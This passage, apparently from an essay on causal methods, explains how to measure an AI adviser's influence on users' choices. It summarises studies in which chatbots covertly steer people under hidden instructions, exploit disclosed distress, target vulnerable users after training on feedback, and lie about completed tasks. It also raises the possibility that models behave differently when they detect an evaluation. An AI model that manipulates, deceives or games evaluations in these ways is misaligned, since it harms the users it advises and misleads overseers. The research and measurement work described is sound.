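| Intention-to-treat effect | 0 points | 16 points |
| LATE | 0 points | 40 points |

The difference comes from the people who were not reminded and did not follow the advice, a group that includes the unreminded compliers. Under the forecaster, this group of 400 has 180 matches. Subtracting the never-followers' 60 leaves 120 matches among 200 compliers, or 60%. Under the steering adviser, the group has 100 matches, and the same subtraction leaves 40 among 200 compliers, or 20%.

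With 1,000 users for each app, the 95% intervals for the two LATEs are roughly −15 to 15 points and 25 to 55 points. A difference this large is much easier to detect than the original app's 10 points.

The compliers' 60% may reflect the forecaster's skill or the compliers' self-selection. The forecaster's LATE of zero also excludes the always-followers, whose rate the course still raises from 80% to 90%. It is clearer that the steering adviser predicts worse than a coin toss, because if nobody followed its recommendations, only 20% to 40% of all users would match them, depending on how many of the always-followers would.

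A steering adviser with a rate as low as 20% may still have information about its users. With two fields, reversing its recommendations to compliers would match 80% of them. An app could get such a low rate by predicting where people were heading and recommending the opposite, or by recommending bookkeeping to everyone when most compliers wanted to go into care.

### The share of people an adviser moves

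An effect of 40 points can understate how persuasive an adviser is, because some people would have matched anyway. Of every 100 compliers, 20 would have matched without following the steering adviser, so following could change the outcome for only the other 80. If it did so for 40 of them, that is half of the people it could have affected.

This fraction is called the *persuasion rate*. The economists DellaVigna and Kaplan proposed a version of it in 2007 to measure how far watching Fox News led Americans to vote Republican. Jun and Lee (2022), in *Identifying the effect of persuasion*, define it as the share of people who would take an action after receiving a message, among those who would not take it otherwise:

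θ = P{Y(1) = 1 | Y(0) = 0}

Nobody observes both outcomes for one person, so estimating θ takes a further assumption, that the message never backfires. For the careers app, this means that nobody who would have entered the recommended field is put off by taking the course. The persuasion rate is then the average effect divided by the share who would not have matched:

θ = {P(Y(1) = 1) − P(Y(0) = 1)} / {1 − P(Y(0) = 1)}

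If the message does backfire for some people, this formula still gives a lower limit on the persuasion rate. For the original app's compliers, that limit is 10/50 = 20%. If following the advice had moved 50 of every 100 compliers into the field and 40 out, the true rate would be 100%, because all 50 who would not otherwise have matched would have been moved in.

When everyone receives the message if and only if the lottery assigns it to them, the two groups' outcomes are enough to calculate the rate. When people choose for themselves, Jun and Lee show that the data determine it for compliers but only limit it for everyone else. For compliers, the formula is

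{P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) − P(Y = 1 | Z = 0)} / {P(Y = 0, F = 0 | Z = 0) − P(Y = 0, F = 0 | Z = 1)}

The numerator is the intention-to-treat effect. The denominator is the share of all users who are compliers and would not match without following the advice. For the steering adviser, the ratio is 0.16/(0.60 − 0.28) = 50%.

Among all 1,000 users, the persuasion rate is between 26% and 78%. It is 26% if following has no effect on always-followers or never-followers, and 78% if following would have given every never-follower a match and no always-follower would have matched without following. Recording who followed improves only the upper limit. The lower limit, 0.16/0.62, can be calculated from just the match rates in the two halves of the lottery.

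A company may also want to know what share of an adviser's successes the advice caused. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) calls this share the *backward* persuasion rate and calculates it by dividing the same effect by the share of people who took the action after getting the message.

| Among compliers | Original app | Forecaster | Steering adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
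| Match rate with following | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Match rate without following | 50% | 60% | 20% |
| Influence | 10 points | 0 points | 40 points |
| Share of would-be non-matches moved to a match | 20% | 0% | 50% |
| Share of followers' matches caused by following | 17% | 0% | 67% |

The last two rows assume no backfiring. Two thirds of the matches among compliers who follow the steering adviser would not have happened otherwise.

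Published persuasion rates are often calculated differently, by dividing the LATE by the share of *all* unencouraged people who did not take the action. For the steering adviser this gives 40/62 = 65% instead of 50%, because it divides an effect on compliers by a share of everybody. Jun and Lee found that the result can exceed 100%. Chen and Yang gave students in China free access to the uncensored internet and encouraged them to use it. Across eleven measures of the students' behaviour and beliefs, the common calculation gave a median persuasion rate of 101% and a maximum of 193%. The rates among compliers were between 39% and 87%.

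Another of Jun and Lee's examples shows how unstable these figures can be when encouragement has little effect. Researchers gave randomly chosen Americans a free subscription to *The Washington Post* and later asked whether they read a newspaper regularly and how they had voted for governor. The subscription raised regular reading from 50% to 56% and voting for the Democrat from 30% to 35%. The persuasion rate was between 7% and 63% for the whole sample and 81% for compliers.

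When Imbens and Rubin's subtraction is applied to the same 701 people, it yields estimates that about 81% of compliers would vote Democratic if they read a newspaper regularly and 4% would if they did not. It is hard to believe that a newspaper changed so many votes. The estimate is also imprecise because compliers were only about 6% of the sample, and the 80% interval for their persuasion rate runs from 12% to 100%. The free subscription may also have led people who already read a newspaper to switch to a different one, which would violate the exclusion restriction.

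### Giving the adviser a random aim

In all these examples, encouragement changes how many people follow an adviser whose recommendations stay the same. A more direct way to measure steering is to change the adviser's goal. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, did this at the University of Bayreuth with a choice that had a right answer.

Investors in the experiment first decided how much to pay into an index fund in each of six periods, between 15 and 100 units. They then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. Provider A took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value. Provider B took 6 units from each payment and 3% of the final value. For a payment of x, A is better whenever

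0.91(x − 2) > 0.97(x − 6)

which means whenever x is below about 66.7. How the index performs makes no difference. Investors learned the exact fees only after choosing x, so the right answer was already fixed when they asked for advice.

The adviser was a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini. For each investor, the researchers randomly chose a provider for the chatbot to promote and instructed it to steer the investor subtly, without ever mentioning this assignment. With a neutral prompt, the same model identified the better provider in 99% of 1,000 tests.

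Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better provider, compared with 87.2% when the chatbot promoted it and 34.4% when the chatbot promoted the worse one. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) reports the fall from 64% to 34% alongside a total of 3,700 participants, but the fall compares 300 investors who had no advice with about 300 whose chatbot promoted the worse provider. Of the 3,700, only 2,300 were investors, and the rest played banks or human advisers.

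The comparison with no advice is also the weaker part of the experiment, because the researchers ran the advice and no-advice conditions on different days, with participants who differed somewhat in age, occupation and region. Adjusting for such differences changed the results little. The comparison between the chatbot's two aims, which found a difference of 52.8 points, does not have this problem because investors from the same group were randomly assigned to one aim or the other.

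It also translates directly into a match rate. Let p be the share who choose the better provider when the chatbot promotes it, and q the share who choose it when the chatbot promotes the other. If each aim is equally likely,

match rate = ½p + ½(1 − q) = ½ + ½(p − q)

If the chatbot influenced nobody, p and q would be equal and the match rate would be 50%, however good the investors were at choosing. The actual match rate is 76.4%. Apart from chance, the extra 26.4 points must come from the chatbot's influence, because a random draw is unrelated to what anybody would have chosen without it.

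| Adviser | Chose better provider when adviser promoted it | Chose better provider when adviser promoted the other | Average match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 76.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the investor's bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% | 77.4% |
| Member of the public on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% | 65.7% |
| Self-described financial adviser on commission | 82.2% | 38.4% | 71.9% |

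Investors with the bank's chatbot knew that the bank could gain from their choice, but the chatbot influenced them just as much. The human advisers earned £2.50 if the investor chose the provider they were promoting. The group with financial advisers had only 200 investors, so its results are less certain.

This design avoids several difficulties of encouragement designs. The analyst doesn't have to decide what counts as following, divide by a first stage or assume that advice works through only one channel. The experiment is meant to measure any effect of a chatbot's tone, including on an investor who would deny having taken its advice. Every investor with a chatbot had to send it at least one message, so the result also covers people who might never have asked for advice.

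For the same reason, Jun and Lee's simplest formula applies. If promotion never backfired, the chatbot persuaded 29.3/63.7 = 46% of the investors who would otherwise have avoided the worse provider. This persuasion rate is more informative than the fall in percentage points when comparing different kinds of investor. Among those who paid in at least 67 units, the share choosing the better provider fell from 87.7% without advice to 48.4% when the chatbot promoted the worse one. Among those who paid in less, it fell from 28.1% to 15.8%. The first fall is more than three times as large, but the persuasion rates are 45% and 44%. The larger investors were apparently no easier to mislead, and their share fell further because more of them would have chosen the better provider without advice.

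Randomising an aim also works with more than two options. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a real catalogue. The researchers had labelled a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so if the promotion had no effect, people would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time, whatever they liked to read. When a chatbot tried to persuade them, 61.2% chose a sponsored book, compared with 22.4% when a search page only listed sponsored books near the top. Salvi and colleagues call the 61.2% a persuasion rate, but it includes people who would have chosen a sponsored book anyway. By Jun and Lee's definition, the rate is about (61.2 − 20)/80 = 52%.

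When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intentions, the share of people choosing a sponsored book fell to 40.7%, still twice the share expected by chance. Only 14.6% of people in that group reported noticing any bias.

These experiments measure how well a chatbot can steer people when researchers tell it to, not whether the advisers people use every day are doing so. An outside researcher usually can't change a commercial adviser's aim, but can still encourage randomly chosen people to use it.

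We also can't infer an adviser's aim from how often people follow it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had some chatbots always argue for the right answer to questions about science, logic and probability, and others always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the helpful chatbots far more than the unhelpful ones (67% against 21%). Without that feedback, the unhelpful chatbots persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful ones 38%, which Jones and colleagues treat as no real difference. Users of a careers app are closer to the participants who got no feedback, since they may wait a year to find out whether the advice was good and never learn what would have happened if they had ignored it.

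## What encouragement designs cannot show about steering

A reminder lottery can miss steering completely if the app steers only people who would follow its advice anyway. Suppose always-followers match 90% of the time when they follow the careers app's advice and 10% when they don't, compliers match 50% of the time either way, and never-followers still match 30% of the time. In each half of the lottery, 100 always-followers produce 90 matches, 200 compliers produce 100 and 200 never-followers produce 60. The match rate is 50% with or without a reminder, so the LATE is zero. Yet following the advice changes the outcome for at least 80 in every 100 always-followers, who make up a fifth of users.

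A larger trial would not help, because an app that steered nobody could produce the same records. Its always-followers might match 90% of the time even without the course. To tell the two apps apart, the company has to randomise something else. It could send no reminders and withhold the new recommendation from a random half of the existing users who come back for one. This assumes that nobody takes the recommended course without seeing the recommendation.

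| | App that steers its always-followers | App that steers nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Always-followers' match rate without following | 10% | 90% |
| Match rate with and without a reminder | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% |
| Match rate when users see the recommendation | 50% | 50% |
| Match rate when the app withholds it | 34% | 50% |

With 1,000 users, the 95% interval for the 16-point difference runs from about 10 to 22 points. Only always-followers enrol without a reminder, so dividing the difference by their share gives 16/0.2 = 80 points, the true effect on them. The 16 points would also include any effect the advice has on people who read it but do not follow it.

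Withholding one recommendation doesn't undo earlier ones. If months of using the app have already convinced always-followers to go into a certain field, they might still match 60% of the time without the latest recommendation. The match rate in the withheld half would then be 44%, and the company would find 6 points of influence instead of 16.

There is some evidence that people's attitudes to an AI adviser change with repeated use. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships every day for five days. How competent and useful the chatbot seemed, and how close people felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on whether it had their personal details. But every group talked to a chatbot, so something else about taking part for five days could have caused the changes.

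The company could avoid this carry-over by withholding recommendations from some users starting the day they join. But it would have to wait longer for results, and some of those users might turn to another chatbot.

### Steering a vulnerable few

An adviser may also steer a few people and treat everyone else normally. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* how training could produce this behaviour. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to earn a thumbs up from users simulated by another language model. In one setting, users told the chatbot about a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs. Most users approved of sound advice, but a few "gameable" ones approved when the chatbot encouraged them to give in.

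Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage the harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could identify them from clues in their background descriptions, even when the descriptions didn't call them gullible. Its scores on standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) were no worse than before the training.

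Williams and colleagues also tried using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in one where the chatbot had learned to lie about having booked a ticket, it learned instead to talk users out of booking. These experiments show that rewarding a model for approval can teach it to target people, but they don't show how often this happens with real users, because the researchers decided how the simulated users would react.

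More recent models can target people without special training. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to advise customers choosing between two options, such as a voucher and a refund. They noted which option each model preferred, then gave it a hidden instruction to promote the other. The customers' messages came in pairs that differed by one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now".

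Twelve of the models used a customer's distress or money trouble to promote the option. Among the nine open models, a plain instruction to promote it increased exploitation of what customers disclosed by 10.4 points more for customers short of money than for those with plenty, and by 6.7 points more for anxious customers than for calm ones. But customers who said they didn't understand the subject faced less exploitation than those who said they did, which an analyst might not have expected. No customer acted on these replies, so the study measures what the models wrote, not how much the replies would influence anyone.

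Averaging over everyone hides this kind of targeting. Suppose following the careers app's advice raises the match rate by 80 points among 2% of compliers and has no effect on the others. The LATE is 0.02 × 80 = 1.6 points, and the intention-to-treat effect is 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.64 points. The company would need about 190,000 users for an 80% chance of detecting that effect, compared with 4,900 for the original app. A small opposite effect on the other compliers could hide the targeting entirely, since the LATE would be zero if following raised the match rate by 49 points among the 2% and lowered it by 1 point among the rest.

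The affected group could be even smaller. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Of the severe problems they looked for, the most common was the potential to badly distort a user's view of reality, which they found in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. That is a share of conversations rather than people, but if an adviser steered one complier in 1,000 by 80 points, a reminder trial would need about 77 million users to detect it.

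The company can run a much smaller trial if it studies only the vulnerable 2% of users. If reminders raise their enrolment by 40 points as well, their intention-to-treat effect is 32 points, and the trial needs only about 80 of them. Finding 80 would mean screening about 4,000 users. As with the users in towns without courses, the company has to identify them before the lottery. With a chatbot, it could run the lottery after users had typed their first message.

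This works only if the analyst looks for the same clues that the adviser responds to. Message pairs like those of Jiang and colleagues are a useful second check, because researchers can test many possible clues with little effort and without exposing anyone to manipulation.

### When advice changes things for everyone

A reminder lottery can't measure influence that equally affects people who get reminders and people who don't. This can happen when advice changes prices, queues or the choices other people have. In their survey of performative prediction, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that if a service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and make the prediction wrong. The extra traffic also delays drivers who never saw the forecast.

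Suppose the careers app has 1,000 users in one town. Without the app, 30% of them would go into care work and 70% into bookkeeping. The app recommends care work to everyone. So many people enrol on the care course that the local college closes its bookkeeping class. The closure pushes another 30% of users into care work, whether or not they got a reminder. Following the advice raises a user's chance of going into care work by a further 10 percentage points.

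| | No app | App, no reminder | App and reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would have gone into care work anyway | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Pushed into care work by the closure | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| Added by following the advice | 0% | 2% | 6% |
| Total in care work | 30% | 62% | 66% |

The reminder trial gives a LATE of (66 − 62)/0.4 = 10 points, which is the correct effect for one more person who follows the advice after the class has closed. But 64% of all users now go into care work, 34 points more than without the app. Following the advice directly accounts for only 4 of those points. The other 30 come from the closure, which the trial does not measure because it affected both halves.

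In the terms of performative prediction, both halves of an encouragement experiment belong to the world after the app's deployment, but steering depends on how that world differs from the one before. *Two-Sided Prioritized Ranking*, a 2025 paper about experiments in online marketplaces, uses the term "global treatment effect" for a similar contrast, the difference between a world where everyone is treated and one where nobody is.

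The company could estimate this effect by introducing the app in randomly chosen towns and comparing them with towns that don't have it. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues used a more detailed version of this design in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?* (2013), which studied help for young, educated job seekers in France. They randomly chose what share of job seekers to help in each of 235 labour markets, from none to all, and then which people to help.

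After eight months, people assigned to get help were more likely to have a stable job than those who were not. But Crépon and colleagues found that these gains didn't last and came partly at the expense of other job seekers, so the programme had very little net benefit. Ignoring interference would have made this programme look better than it was, whereas in the careers example it hides most of the app's influence.

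Randomising towns requires many towns, because the sample size depends mainly on their number. It also doesn't remove interference between towns, which could arise if one model serves them all. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) explains how this can happen on a video platform. If a trial changes what treated users watch, the shared model may learn from their behaviour and change what it recommends to the control group. Videos that become popular with treated users may also rank higher for everyone. Both effects shrink the measured difference between the groups.

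Interference within couples can make the estimate too large instead. Suppose a reminder to one spouse leads both to enrol, and each gains 10 points from their own course and 5 from what the other learns. The reminded spouse's match rate rises by 15 points, and the usual calculation attributes all 15 to their own course. Vazquez-Bare (2020), in *Causal Spillover Effects Using Instrumental Variables*, shows that under such interference the ratio is generally a weighted sum of several effects, with weights that total more than one. If only people who get a reminder can enrol, researchers who know who is married to whom can estimate the two effects separately. *Policy-relevant causal effect estimation using instrumental variables with interference* (2025) derives upper and lower limits for cases where each person has one peer or several.

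### When the adviser changes

An estimate of influence describes the adviser that people used during the trial. The company may later retrain it, change its instructions or find a new way to make money from it. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, the open models promoted the option they had not preferred in 13.9% of replies when not instructed to. Adding a sentence that told them to get the customer to choose that option raised the rate to 54.1%. Offering them points for success and telling them to think about what the customer believed, wanted and feared raised it to 69.3%. A trial that ended before the company added such instructions would be a poor guide to the adviser's influence afterwards.

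An update to the AI during the trial can also make the estimate misleading. If the LATE is zero for the first half of the trial and 40 points after the update, the estimate for the whole trial is about 20 points, which is not the effect of either version.

Retraining can also make an adviser's earlier influence look like accurate prediction. In the town where the college closed its bookkeeping class, 64% of users in the app's records now go into care work. A model trained on those records would recommend care work to everyone, because that is the most common outcome. A model trained on records from before the app would have recommended bookkeeping, which 70% of users were heading for.

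Researchers call a model like the retrained one *performatively stable*, meaning it is the best available model for the data it produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber and point out that another model might still make fewer errors. Here, recommending bookkeeping to everyone could have matched at least 70% of users, if it didn't put anyone off.

An adviser might also behave differently with trial participants than with other users. The company might give participants a more carefully tested version, or the model might detect signs of an evaluation and respond more cautiously. The estimate could then be correct for the participants but not for other users.

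The company can reduce these problems by permanently running a small lottery. It could withhold recommendations from a random 1% of users, record which version and instructions everyone else had, and make a separate estimate for each version. With 100,000 users per version, it could measure the effect of seeing recommendations to within about 3 points. The lottery should run within the app's ordinary traffic, without giving the model any sign of who is taking part. This would not show how the next version will behave, but the company could try that version on a random share of users before giving it to everyone.

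### Useful instruction or manipulation

Even an accurate estimate of influence doesn't show whether the influence did people any good. The steering adviser in the earlier example raised compliers' match rate from 20% to 60%. It could have produced the same increase by directing them to an excellent course that taught them bookkeeping and helped them find work, or by falsely telling them that every other kind of job was about to disappear.

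Google DeepMind researchers distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts and sound reasons that they can examine for themselves. Manipulation bypasses or weakens their ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. On this account, the process of manipulation always harms people, even if they end up better off.

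The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how successfully it changed people's beliefs and behaviour. The size of an effect therefore can't prove whether an adviser was manipulative or honest. To find out how it persuaded people, an analyst has to examine what it told them.

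To find out whether people benefit, the company must measure another outcome, which it can study with the same lottery. Suppose steering advisers A and B both raise compliers' match rate by 40 points. Reminded users of A earn £800 a year more on average than unreminded users, while reminded users of B earn £600 a year less. Dividing by the first stage of 0.4 gives an average gain of £2,000 a year for A's compliers and an average loss of £1,500 a year for B's.

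Benefit should be measured by something the adviser can't easily influence. Whether a person's career matches the recommendation is a poor measure because the adviser chooses the recommendation. It could raise its match rate by recommending "office work" instead of bookkeeping, without changing anyone's career. Ratings inside the app are also easy to influence, since the app could ask for them just after complimenting the user.

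Earnings from tax records are much harder to manipulate, but some people would gladly accept lower pay for shorter hours. Before the lottery and before the app recommends anything, the company could therefore ask users what they want from a job. A year later, staff who don't know which group each person was in could score that person's job against the original answers. But if the company then rewarded the adviser for high scores, the adviser might learn to favour jobs that match those answers but have problems the answers don't cover.

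### Why satisfaction can mislead

Asking people whether the advice helped them may not reveal steering, because they may not notice that an adviser has misled them. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, randomly assigned 233 people to a neutral chatbot or one of two manipulative ones. The participants considered hypothetical problems, and the researchers had decided in advance which responses were harmful. In emotional problems, such as a conflict with someone, people switched to a harmful response in 42.3% of cases after talking to a chatbot with a hidden aim, compared with 12.8% after talking to the neutral one. Yet 86.4% called the manipulative chatbot helpful, and 87.1% said the same of the neutral one.

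People may even prefer advice that makes them behave worse. In one of the experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 participants talked to a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives. A random half got a sycophantic version that tended to endorse what they had done. They became more convinced that they were right, and their willingness to repair the relationship was 10% lower than in the other group. But they rated the chatbot's responses 9% higher for quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again, so a company that relied on these ratings would have chosen the sycophantic version.

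*Who's in Charge?* also reports a similar pattern in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real Claude users. Sharma, McCain and colleagues found that the share of positive ratings was higher than average in conversations that appeared to have led users to adopt false beliefs, and lower in those where users appeared to have acted against their own values, often with signs of regret. This suggests that users' ratings reflect harm mainly when users recognise it. However, the comparison is not randomised, and people who choose to leave ratings may differ from other users.

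Satisfaction is hardest to interpret when advice changes what people want. Suppose a user rates her interest in two fields on a 10-point scale, before and after talking to the careers app.

| | Care work | Bookkeeping |
|---|---|---|
| Before the advice | 4 | 7 |
| After the advice | 8 | 5 |

She goes into care work and reports a satisfaction of 8. Without the app, she would have become a bookkeeper and reported 7. A trial that measured satisfaction perfectly would show that the app made her 1 point better off. She is 3 points worse off in care work than in bookkeeping by her original ratings, and 3 points better off by her new ones.

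Randomisation can't settle whether a user's original ratings or her new ones should count. She might report an 8 because the app arranged a week's work in a care home and she discovered that she loved it, in which case her new ratings are better informed. She might also report an 8 because the app kept telling her that she was born to care for others, in which case her original ratings may be a better guide.

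The company could learn more by later giving users accurate information about pay, hours, the alternatives and what the adviser was designed to promote. It could then ask whether they would make the same choice again. If many say no, the advice probably worked by leaving something out. A yes is harder to interpret, because someone who has spent a year training for a job has reasons to defend the decision even if the advice was bad.
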